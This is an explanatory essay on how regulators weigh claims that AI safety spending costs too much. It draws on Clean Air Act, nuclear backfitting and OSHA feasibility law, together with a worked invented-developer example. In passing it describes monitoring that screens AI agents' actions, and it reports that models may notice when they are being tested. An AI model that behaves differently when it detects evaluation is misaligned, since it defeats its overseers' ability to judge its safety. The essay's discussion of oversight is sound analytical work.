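# Whether cost can justify spending less on AI safety: how regulators test the claim

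## Three ways to say that safety costs too much

AI developers spend money, computing power and time on keeping their systems from doing harm. This safety spending covers studying how models behave, testing them before release, blocking dangerous requests, monitoring systems in use and guarding them against theft. A cost argument is a claim that a developer should drop, weaken or delay one of these measures because of what it costs. Factory owners, polluters, nuclear operators and railways have made similar arguments to their regulators for decades, and those regulators have developed several tests for judging them.

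Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can make the argument too. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, reported that the company called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" in a draft prospectus and said it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive talent and safety. Anthropic did not argue for spending less on safety, but others could use its statement to do so.

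"Safety costs too much" can mean at least three things:

- The measure is not worth its cost, because the harm it prevents is smaller than what it takes to prevent it (the worth claim).
- The firm, or the whole industry, cannot afford it, however much harm it would prevent (the affordability claim).
- The measure is pointless or ruinous while competitors do without it (the competition claim).

Any one of these claims can be true when the others are false. A rich firm may rightly refuse a measure that does almost nothing. A small firm may be unable to pay for one that would save many lives. A measure that the whole industry could easily afford may still put the only company that adopts it out of business. People still conflate the claims, often in one sentence ("we can't afford this when nobody else is doing it"), and the evidence that would settle one may have no bearing on the others.

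### What counts as safety spending

Five kinds of work make up most of it.

- Research: scientists try to find out what goes on inside a model and how to make it behave as intended. A team might look for the internal signals that accompany a false answer. Anthropic counts such work as safety work, along with evaluation tests, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).
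- Testing: staff or outside experts check what a model does before the public gets it. OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after a poor showing in safety evaluations, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).
- Safeguards: developers put barriers between the model and people who would misuse it, such as a filter that refuses to help design a biological weapon. Anthropic also runs "trusted access" programmes for this purpose, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.
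- Monitoring: people or programs watch the system while it works. Anthropic told the public that it screens every action of the AI agents on its main internal platform before the agent carries it out. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the scale: more than a billion decisions in August 2026, of which the screening blocked about one in 47,000.
- Security: the developer keeps thieves away from the model, for instance by vetting new staff. Anthropic warned investors that somebody might take a job there under a false identity to get at its secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

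Safeguards take computing power and time as well as money. Monitoring a billion decisions uses a great deal of computing power, and testing takes weeks. The extra computing power, money or time that a safeguard adds to building or running a model is its safety overhead. Delay can be the largest part of this overhead and the hardest to find in the accounts, because its cost is whatever the model would have earned in the meantime. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* noted that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns.

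Computing has a similar hidden cost. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more computing than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the company uses an hour of chip time to run a safety monitor, it cannot sell that hour or use it for research. The lost sale or experiment may be worth far more than the electricity and the rent on the chip.

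### An invented developer and its safeguard

An invented developer has annual revenue of $40 billion and profit of $4 billion. The size is realistic, since Anthropic's revenue ran at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The developer can install a safeguard that costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The accident kills 10,000 people in version A of the case and 1 million in version B.

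Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Without the safeguard, version A has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths, so its expected harm is 10 deaths a year. This is an average, because in almost every year nobody dies and very rarely 10,000 people do. The safeguard halves the probability, so it avoids 5 expected deaths a year in version A and 500 in version B.

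To compare deaths with dollars, analysts usually use the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) defines it as what people would pay for small cuts in risk that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. If someone will pay $1,000 a year to cut her yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, her value of a statistical life is $10 million, because 10,000 people like her would together pay $10 million a year to prevent an average of one death a year. The name misleads people, since the figure is based on small changes in risk and is not the price of a known person's life.

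The invented case values a statistical life at $13 million throughout. This figure is illustrative but close to official practice. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the accident happens | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
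| Expected deaths a year without the safeguard | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with it | 5 | 500 |
| Expected deaths avoided a year | 5 | 500 |
| Cost for each expected death avoided | $40 million | $400,000 |
| Value of the deaths avoided, at $13 million each | $65 million | $6.5 billion |

The table leaves out injuries, property damage and lost output, which a full analysis would include. It also takes the two probabilities as given, but nobody has them for real AI systems.

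Marginal cost is the cost of the next step, as opposed to the cost of the whole. Suppose the developer could buy a lighter version of the safeguard for $50 million that cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 10 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, and that the other $150 million pays only for the last step from 6 to 5. In version A, the lighter safeguard avoids 4 expected deaths at $12.5 million each, just under the $13 million price. The last step avoids one expected death for $150 million. Someone who looks only at the average, $40 million per death avoided, would reject the lighter safeguard along with the last step. Much of the argument about whether safety is worth the cost is about the last step, so it helps to ask whether a firm is objecting to that step or to the whole safeguard.

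The price put on a life is open to dispute at the extremes. The US Department of Transportation assumes that people pay in proportion to risk when risks are small, and warns that this breaks down once the payment takes a large share of someone's income. Version B raises the opposite problem, that the risk to each person may be too small. If the risk fell evenly on the world's eight billion people, the safeguard would cut each person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 16 million, far below the range in which economists observe what people pay. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote about catastrophes, chose a value of only $50,000 a life for a particle-accelerator accident that destroys the planet, because the probability was so tiny. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on whether a court could halt such an experiment, rejects this discount, arguing that a life does not lose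 value because the chance of losing it is small. It multiplies $5 million by the population of the Earth.

The objection has moral force, but it is partly mistaken, because the official figure is a price for reductions in risk, not a measure of what a life is worth. Whether people pay in proportion for very small reductions is an empirical question. The answer matters because at $50,000 a life, the 500 deaths avoided in version B would count for $25 million, and a safeguard that had looked well worth its cost would fail.

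### What each claim needs, and who has the evidence

To show that a measure is not worth its cost, a developer has to establish what the measure costs at the margin, how likely the accident is with and without it, how bad the accident would be, and what price to put on the harm. Government agencies publish prices for harm. The developer knows what the measure costs and has the best evidence on probability, from its test results and incident records, but that evidence is thin. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic told investors its models may notice when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can establish about safety.

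The size of the worst case usually decides the result, and no company's records contain it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs everyone's welfare and faces some chance that AI ends humanity. Even with the model's risk probabilities at 1%, the bottom of the range that AI experts give, the planner would pay at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid the danger. That result assumes that the harm is extinction and that the payment removes the risk completely. It is therefore an upper limit on what safety could be worth, and it is not evidence that any particular safeguard works. The amount is very different for an accident that kills 10,000 people, as in version A.

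The worth claim also depends on whose costs and harms are counted. According to CBS News, Anthropic conceded to investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. A company can lose no more than it owns, so most of the harm in version B would fall on people who hold no shares in it. When a developer says that returns on safety are unclear, as Anthropic did, it may well be right about returns to the company, but a regulator needs to know how much harm would be avoided for everyone.

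Affordability depends on revenue, profit, cash, the ability to borrow, and how much of the cost customers would bear through higher prices. It does not depend on the probability of harm or the number of deaths. The invented developer's profit would fall from $4 billion to $3.8 billion, so it could clearly afford the cost. An affordability claim about an industry needs the same figures for its weaker members, because a cost that barely affects the leader may close a smaller rival.

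Here too the firm holds the evidence, though investors and auditors see much of it. Anthropic disclosed much of its financial information in its public filing of 26 October 2026, but the figures need careful reading. The company's net loss for the first half of the year was more than a hundred times its operating loss, mostly because of an accounting charge on instruments that convert into shares. A firm can also lose money because it has chosen to spend heavily on growth, and such a loss is little evidence of whether it could pay for a safeguard.

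The accounts do not show safety spending. Anthropic did not state the amount in its draft prospectus, and it does not disclose how it decides the split of computing between training, research and customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates AI companies' spending from outside, divides that spending into research computing, other computing, staff and the rest, with no line for safety. On 17 September 2026, shortly before the press reported on the draft prospectus, Anthropic did publish shares of computing, but no sums of money. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing for its AI research went to safety, as did 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. Soni explains that work which served safety and capability equally was counted as capability, so a different convention would give safety a larger share for the same week.

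The competition claim combines two claims. One is that the safeguard is pointless because the danger stays the same whatever one firm does. Arithmetic alone does not support this. If four developers each run a 1 in 1,000 risk and one halves its own, the other three are as dangerous as before, but the 500 expected deaths avoided in version B are still avoided. The safeguard becomes pointless only if the risk moves elsewhere, for example because users leave for a rival without that protection. So the developer needs evidence of how many users would leave and what they would do with the rival's product.

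The claim that safety spending is ruinous means that the firm would lose customers, investors or staff to rivals that spend less. Some analysts told Reuters that no leading laboratory would slow down when this could hand rivals an advantage. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but will not slow the frontier on its own. These opinions and intentions don't measure a loss. OpenAI and Anthropic did accept delays in 2026, apparently without ruin, though only the two companies know what the delays cost. Even if a firm had good evidence that it would lose out to rivals, the natural remedy would be to require the same of those rivals, which is an odd result for an argument that safety costs too much.

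No single company can prove the claim from its own records, because the claim depends on what its rivals spend. A regulator that could demand figures from every developer might be able to. Anthropic proposed a voluntary start in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, publishing some of its own numbers and promising to embed outside evaluators with access to its systems and data. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and asks for auditors with extensive access to check how much computing each company gives to safety. Since auditors would struggle to tell safety work from work that makes models more capable, it would have companies publish the code and outputs instead. Inside access does not guarantee a full public report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated from inside how far AI was speeding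 up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's statement that the published report lacks some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

### Four tests

Regulators have four main ways of considering a cost argument, and these differ in which claims they allow. Regulators seldom consider rivals' behaviour separately, because a rule usually applies to the whole industry at once.

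A safety floor is a level of protection that a firm must meet whatever it costs. If a law set the floor at a yearly accident chance of 1 in 2,000, the invented developer would have to install the safeguard or something equally good, regardless of its profit or the $13 million.

A feasibility test requires every measure that an industry can carry out technically and survive economically. Regulators using this test consider the affordability claim but not the worth claim, so they would normally reach the same result for versions A and B.

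Reasonable practicability, the British standard, requires a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A firm can refuse a measure only if the cost exceeds the benefit by a wide margin. In version A the cost is about three times the value of the deaths avoided, and the dispute would be over whether that is grossly disproportionate.

Cost-benefit analysis compares a safeguard's total cost with the monetary value of the harm it prevents, giving neither side extra weight. The safeguard fails in version A, where it costs $200 million and prevents $65 million of harm, and passes in version B, where the value of the harm prevented is more than thirty times the cost.

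## Safety floors where cost is not heard, and what nuclear regulators weigh above them

A legislature can keep cost arguments out of a safety decision by telling the regulator to consider only health. Congress did this in the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Section 109 tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air to the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". When the EPA revised its limits for ozone and airborne particles in July 1997, a trucking association, other companies and three states sued. They wanted the agency to weigh the cost of meeting the limits.

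In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets air quality standards under section 109 of the Clean Air Act. The challengers' best argument was that cost itself damages health, because a very strict limit might close whole industries and leave the people who depended on them poorer and therefore sicker. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, accepted this but replied that Congress had known it. Congress had commissioned a study of what clean air would cost before it passed the 1970 version of the Act. It then let the EPA waive a deadline for a plant that had no means of complying and whose operation was essential to public health or welfare. Other sections explicitly told the agency to consider cost, for example when deciding how soon new car standards should take effect. Because Congress had mentioned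 cost so plainly in those sections, Scalia would not read it into the general words of section 109.

In *Whitman*, the Court ruled on what Congress had decided without judging whether the decision was wise. Critics asked, as in Resources' *Clean Air Is the Sky the Limit*, how disproportionate a burden Americans were willing to bear for clean air. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, had some sympathy with that worry. He thought regulators should normally be free to consider cost where a law is silent, so that they can put resources where they save the most lives. He made an exception here because the record showed that Congress wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology. Nobody can do more than guess the cost of technology that doesn't exist yet, and Congress could reasonably have thought that arguing over guesses was not worth the delay. The same reasoning applies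 to AI, because engineers are still inventing many of the safeguards.

The EPA may still consider some bad effects of its own rules. Ozone in the lower atmosphere may help prevent cataracts and skin cancer, and Breyer noted that the agency can weigh this when it sets the ozone limit. A firm facing a floor of this kind can therefore object that a measure would do more harm to health than good, but not that it is expensive.

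### Pleading hardship under a floor

*Union Electric v. EPA* (1976) concerned the next stage, when firms have to meet the limits. Each state submits a plan to the EPA for bringing its air within the national limits. Missouri's plan restricted sulphur dioxide from Union Electric's three coal-fired power stations around St Louis. The company did not challenge the plan within the 30 days allowed, and instead obtained one-year exemptions. In 1974, after two of the exemptions had run out, the EPA notified the company that its plants were breaking the rules. Union Electric then argued in court that economic and technical difficulties made compliance impossible.

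The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that neither the EPA nor judges reviewing its approval could reject a state's plan for meeting health-based limits as infeasible. Congress had set a three-year deadline for meeting the limits and intended it to apply even where nobody yet knew how to meet it. The Senate committee had written that existing polluters should meet the standard or close down. The justices added that, in a literal sense, no plan is infeasible, because a plant can always shut down.

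Congress did let firms plead hardship at several points. A state could demand less of a struggling firm and more of others, as long as the air met the national limits, and it could also grant an exemption later. A governor could ask the EPA for two more years, or for a one-year postponement if a plant was essential to national security or public health. When the EPA caught a violator, it could order compliance within a "reasonable" time instead of prosecuting. A firm that said it could not afford to comply might therefore get a smaller share of the clean-up or a later deadline, but its claim did not change how clean the air eventually had to be.

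### Adequate protection and the tier above it

American nuclear law sets a safety floor regardless of cost, and allows cost to be weighed for protection above it. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The main dispute over cost concerned backfitting, which means ordering changes to a plant that already has its licence.

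The NRC's first backfit rule, of 1970, allowed the agency to order a change that gave substantial additional protection. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a reactor in Pennsylvania, complained that the rule had not required the agency to look systematically at older plants. The chairman of the NRC's own reform task force objected that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the agency adopted a new rule that required the benefits of a backfit to justify its cost, except for changes needed to avoid "undue risk", its other name for inadequate protection. But the agency said it would consider cost whenever it revised its view of what undue risk meant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sued and argued that the NRC could never consider cost in backfitting.

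In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, and must then impose it on every plant "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". The NRC may order improvements above that level but does not have to, so it may weigh their cost, even by strict cost-benefit analysis. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it allowed cost to influence the level of adequate protection.

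The judges relied partly on earlier decisions. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a construction permit for a reactor on the understanding that the company was building at its own risk, and that the money it had spent would not count when it applied to operate the plant. In 1973 the NRC's predecessor refused to balance the risks of a plant in Maine against its benefits, because the need for a plant does not make it safer. Both points would apply to an AI developer that has already spent billions on training a model, or that has a very useful one to sell.

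One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, declined to join the part about the floor, because neither side disputed it and the court had no need to rule on it. The NRC still rewrote its rule in 1988 to match. According to NRC guidelines, the agency does not consider cost when it ensures, defines or redefines adequate protection, or when it makes a plant comply with existing requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged this version too and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), a legal digest, records that the court found the revised rule valid on its face.

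The rule now in force, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, works in steps:

1. The NRC asks whether the change is a backfit at all. It is one if it alters a plant's equipment, design or procedures because of a new or different requirement that came after a set date, such as the date of the operating licence.
2. The NRC asks whether the plant needs the change to comply with existing requirements or to provide adequate protection, or whether the agency is redefining what counts as adequate. In any of these cases it needs no cost analysis, and it must always order a change that adequate protection requires. Cost may then help it to choose between two methods only if both reach the required level.
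3. For any other change, the NRC asks whether overall protection would increase substantially. If not, it cannot order the change.
4. Finally, the NRC asks whether that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs, including the cost of shutting the plant while engineers do the work.

The third step makes it harder for the NRC to order a change in the upper tier than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. Suppose a change costs $10,000 and prevents harm worth $100,000. Cost-benefit analysis would favour it, but the NRC could not order it if the gain in safety was too small to be substantial. The NRC also has to produce the analysis. The GAO, Congress's audit office, had argued that utilities should not have to obey new staff positions without a documented finding of a substantial gain. So cost counts in the upper tier, but the burden is on the NRC to show that a measure is worth its cost,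 not on the plant's owner to show that it isn't.

### Putting a price on a dose of radiation

To compare a safety gain with its cost, analysts need to put a monetary value on the radiation exposure a change would prevent. They add up everyone's doses in person-rem (the rem is an American unit of radiation dose). If 1,000 people each receive a tenth of a rem, the total is 100 person-rem.

Under the linear no-threshold model, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. Expected deaths therefore depend only on the total dose, not on how many people share it. If each person-rem carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer, then at the $13 million per statistical life used in the invented AI case, avoiding one person-rem is worth $13 million divided by 2,000, or $6,500.

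Suppose a reactor has 30 years left to run. A proposed change would halve the yearly chance of a large release of radiation, and such a release would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a release without the change | 10 in 1,000,000 |
| Yearly chance with it | 5 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected dose avoided a year | 25 person-rem |
| Expected dose avoided in 30 years | 750 person-rem |
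| Value at $6,500 per person-rem | about $4.9 million |

The change passes if the equipment costs $4 million, but fails if the plant must also stop for ten days and lose $200,000 a day, which raises the cost to $6 million. If the true chance of a release were twice the estimate, both with and without the change, the benefit would double to about $9.8 million and the change would pass even with the shutdown. The table also leaves out the value of evacuated land and the ruined reactor, and it gives a cancer avoided in 30 years the same weight as one avoided now.

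The Union of Concerned Scientists raised two of these problems in the 1987 case. It complained that the NRC's analysis ignored the money saved by preventing an accident, and that the agency relied too much on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the combinations of failures that could cause one. The court did not rule on either complaint because it had already struck down the rule.

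The early history of the method supports the second complaint. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, describe how the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chances of core damage, radioactive release and public deaths. The study relied on uncertain data about how often equipment fails, and it overlooked causes of accidents such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979, though the approach lasted. An AI developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe would have much less failure data than nuclear engineers, who could at least count failures of pumps and valves.

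### Vents after Fukushima

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the NRC had to sort a set of new measures into the two tiers. One measure was to require reliable hardened vents, which are built to withstand high pressure and let operators release steam before it breaks the containment structure around a reactor. According to the NRC's published table of backfit decisions, the agency required these vents on the ground of adequate protection, so it did not have to justify their cost.

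It then went further and required vents that would work in a severe accident, when the reactor core is badly damaged. It used the upper tier for these, so it had to argue that they brought a substantial gain at a justified cost. It also ordered new instruments for spent fuel pools, under an exemption from the usual analysis. The orders that followed this one accident therefore had three different legal grounds, and cost had a formal role in only some of them.

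The NRC justified the severe-accident vents with qualitative arguments as well as numbers. The main one was defence in depth, which means having several different barriers so that people stay safe when one fails. An extra barrier is useful partly because it protects people in accidents that nobody has foreseen, which a risk assessment can't include. A filter to trap radioactive particles in the vented steam would raise the same difficulty, because it would help only in an accident that the other equipment is supposed to prevent.

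Qualitative factors are hard to weigh against cost because they have no measured size. In the reactor example, the calculated benefit is $4.9 million and the cost, including the shutdown, is $6 million. It seems reasonable for defence in depth to make up the $1.1 million gap. But if the change cost $60 million, a regulator could use the same two or three sentences about defence in depth to justify a gap of about $55 million, because the backfit rule doesn't limit how much such factors can count. A regulator that uses them should at least state the size of the gap they are meant to cover.

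### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. He told it to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), under which plants keep doses below the legal limits and then reduce them further where they reasonably can. He also told it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model behind ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead.

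The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the agency would drop ALARA and adopt a "graded approach" to managing doses, which The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) describes as based on risk and operating circumstances. The NRC kept the linear model. It considered treating any dose below a fixed line as safe, but rejected the idea because the science does not support such a line. It judged its existing dose limits sufficient for adequate protection, though it proposed raising some thresholds for public doses and for releases from plants. The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment.

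The NRC made its position harder to defend by keeping the linear model while dropping ALARA. If the model is right, doses under the limit still cause some cancers, so cutting them has value. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Reuters that the proposal would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, replied that the agency was clarifying its rules without lowering its safety standards. The agency argues that ALARA leaves too much to inspectors' opinions and leads to excessive caution.

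Some of that criticism of ALARA may be fair, but the regulator could address it and keep the duty by publishing a price per person-rem and requiring every reduction that costs less. At the illustrative $6,500, a plant would have to spend $1,000 to avoid a person-rem but could refuse to spend $50,000. This rule would be as clear as a fixed limit and would still secure the cheap reductions. It might not have satisfied the industry, because firms also object to the linear model on which such a price is based.

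The dose proposal is one of several. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One Rule* describes a 553-page plan that combines 17 changes to how the NRC licenses and oversees reactors, from emergency preparedness to where companies may build. Nieh hoped to give the commissioners a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The NRC has finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from Department of Energy and Department of Defense reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that some commenters feared weaker standards, and that the agency added a subsection to confirm that the standards stay the same. It also reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than usual, and that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people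 leaving were the most senior and experienced. The NRC needs such people to judge what adequate protection requires, so the safety floor could weaken in practice even if the law stayed the same.

AI companies have a stake in nuclear regulation because they want nuclear power for their data centres. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that these companies' claims of urgency have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to abandon tested principles without a tested replacement. They wrote in 2025, before the NRC published its proposal, which bore out their concern about ALARA but not about the linear model. Trump also had other motives for the order, including his aim of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, and the US nuclear industry had long complained about ALARA.

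### Did safety rules make nuclear power too expensive?

These reforms rest on a familiar cost argument, that safety rules made reactors so expensive that hardly anyone would build them. Supporters of the data-reuse rule told the NRC that the traditional route to a licence was slow and expensive. The 1985 complaint that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars was a similar argument.

The total cost of backfits, however large, cannot show that safety rules are to blame for the rising cost of reactors. That cost also depends on wages, materials, interest, engineering mistakes and how many similar plants the builder has finished before. Interest alone can be large, since Guerra and Khlaaf estimate that developing a nuclear plant takes ten to twenty years. A critic who blames safety rules has to work out how much each cause contributed to the growth in cost, and then which safety measures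 were worth their cost. The 1985 complaint, as the court quoted it, does neither.

Its more useful point is that backfitting brought uncertainty and delay. A rule can be expensive because it requires a lot or because nobody can tell what it will require next year, and the second problem is cheaper to fix. Nieh similarly said in 2026 that clear radiation rules would help companies choose shielding and materials for new reactors. But a strict limit can be just as clear as a lax one. If unpredictability is the main source of expense, the regulator can settle the requirements early without changing the level of protection.

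Nieh also said he did not expect existing reactors to make major changes if the NRC dropped ALARA. If he is right, dropping it would save those plants little, though ALARA may have made them pay for thicker shielding when they were built. His forecast is thin evidence because he was defending the proposal, but it counts somewhat against the idea that ALARA is a crushing burden on plants now running.

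If safety rules were shown to be linked to the decline of nuclear construction, the implications would depend on which tier of rules was responsible. If upper-tier measures drove the cost increase and prevented little harm, the regulator made a mistake and should correct it. If adequate protection itself made reactors unaffordable, the law worked as Congress wrote it, because a company that cannot pay for adequate protection does not get a licence. Someone may still think the floor was too high, but that depends on how much risk people should accept, not on the builder's finances.

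### A floor for the invented developer

Suppose a regulator judges the invented AI developer's 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a serious accident intolerable and sets the floor at 6 in 10,000. The developer's $4 billion profit and the $13 million value of a statistical life no longer matter. In version A, where the accident kills 10,000 people, the full $200 million safeguard failed a cost-benefit analysis, but the developer must now reduce its risk anyway.

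Under a rule like the NRC's, the developer could normally meet the floor with the lighter safeguard instead of the full one. The lighter one costs $50 million and brings the chance down to exactly 6 in 10,000. The last step, from 6 in 10,000 to 5, costs another $150 million and would belong to the upper tier. In version A, the regulator could not justify requiring it. In version B, where the accident kills a million people, the same step prevents 100 expected deaths a year, worth $1.3 billion. That easily justifies the cost, and the regulator would then have to show only that the gain is substantial.

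If the regulator sets the floor at 5 in 10,000, the developer must pay the extra $150 million in both versions. In version A this is a very expensive way to save one expected life a year, but the developer cannot legally argue that the cost is too high. A small change in the floor can affect spending more than all the cost-benefit analysis done above it. The example also shows that a floor should depend on how bad the accident would be, since a limit on probability alone is the same for an accident that kills 10,000 people and one that kills a million.

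### Who decides where the floor lies

Neither the Clean Air Act nor the Atomic Energy Act states its safety floor as a number. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that "adequate protection" has no self-evident meaning and does not mean zero risk, so the NRC has to decide which measures it requires. The Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Whitman*, because ozone and fine particles cause some harm at any concentration above zero, which leaves no natural place to set the limit. The challengers argued that Congress had therefore given the EPA the power to make law. The Court disagreed, holding that Congress does not have to specify how much harm is too much.

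This discretion lets an official who thinks a limit is too expensive call the remaining risk acceptable without mentioning cost. Breyer wrote that the EPA may ask what risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live", and that people accept risks from football equipment that they would not accept from drinking water. The challengers in *Whitman* suspected that the EPA was already secretly considering cost. Scalia answered that proof of this would be a reason to strike down the limits. Such proof would be hard to find.

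The NRC could also classify a measure it wants as necessary for adequate protection, which requires no cost analysis, to avoid having to justify the cost. The backfit rule requires a documented evaluation whenever the agency does this, which gives a court something to examine, but the classification still involves judgement. The D.C. Circuit suspected the NRC of deliberately making its 1985 rule vague, and an agency that wanted more room to consider cost could try the same again.

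A floor for AI would have a further difficulty, because much of the evidence about the risk would come from the company that has to meet it. Even if a developer could not argue about cost, it could argue that its risk was already below the floor. If the floor is 6 in 10,000, a developer with a true risk of 10 in 10,000 saves $50 million a year by persuading the regulator that its risk is 5 in 10,000. Nuclear regulators can partly avoid this problem by requiring particular equipment and inspecting it, so that nobody has to agree on a probability before each order. An AI regulator could likewise require specified tests, monitoring and security, but it would need staff who could tell whether those measures worked.

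## The feasibility test: could the industry survive the cost?

Under a safety floor, a firm's finances don't affect the decision. American law on poisonous substances at work considers finances only to find out whether an industry could survive a limit. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set limits on the dust, fumes and chemicals that workers breathe or touch. Each limit must be the one that best protects every worker from serious damage to health over a working life, "to the extent feasible". Three court decisions in 1980 and 1981 worked out most of what that phrase means.

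### A significant risk comes first

OSHA used to presume that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe, and it set limits at the lowest feasible level. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The justices rejected a new limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia, because OSHA had not shown that the existing limit left workers in enough danger. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but would also have required a rule's costs to bear a reasonable relation to its benefits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*.

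In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), a case about silica dust, the D.C. Circuit restated that OSHA must find it more likely than not that long-term exposure at current levels poses a significant risk and that a change in practices would reduce that risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance that exposure will kill a worker can reasonably count as significant, and a 1 in a billion chance probably does not. OSHA does not have to calculate the exact probability or be scientifically certain.

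The requirement to show a significant risk can end a case before anyone discusses cost. An appeals court first spared cottonseed oil mills from OSHA's 1978 limits on cotton dust because it found too little evidence that the mills could afford to comply. When OSHA looked again, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, it found too little evidence that lower limits would reduce a significant risk, even though medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance.

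### The strictest limit the industry can meet

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, a disease that can leave people too breathless to work. At least 35,000 current and retired cotton workers, about 1 in 12, had its most disabling form. In 1978 OSHA limited the dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre in yarn making, with looser limits for other processes. The industry had proposed 500 for yarn. OSHA expected about 25% of yarn workers to have at least a mild form of the disease at 500, and 13% at 200. Yarn making employed between 126,000 and 200,000 people, so by that estimate the stricter limit would spare between 15,000 and 24,000 workers from the disease.

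The industry argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). Justice William Brennan took "feasible" in its dictionary sense, "capable of being done", and noted that Congress had explicitly required cost-benefit comparisons in other laws. If cost-benefit analysis favoured a limit of 1,000 but the industry could achieve 500, a cost-benefit requirement would force OSHA to choose 1,000, and the words "to the extent feasible" would have no effect.

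Feasibility also limits how much OSHA can demand. A textile union wanted a limit of 100 micrograms, but OSHA refused because the industry did not have the technology to meet it. Brennan also suggested that if one respirator protected a worker as well as five, OSHA might have to settle for one, even if the industry could afford five. His example would not help a firm whose cheaper measure was slightly worse.

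A rule can be technically feasible even if it requires technology that does not yet exist, as long as the agency has substantial evidence that companies working hard and in good faith could develop it in time. When OSHA cut the silica limit in 2016, most firms in hydraulic fracturing (breaking rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas) were far from meeting the new limit. OSHA gave them five years, relying partly on an inventor who had developed one dust control in three years. The judges applied this standard and accepted OSHA's reasoning. AI developers could face the same reasoning over safeguards that exist only as prototypes.

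### What it means for an industry to survive

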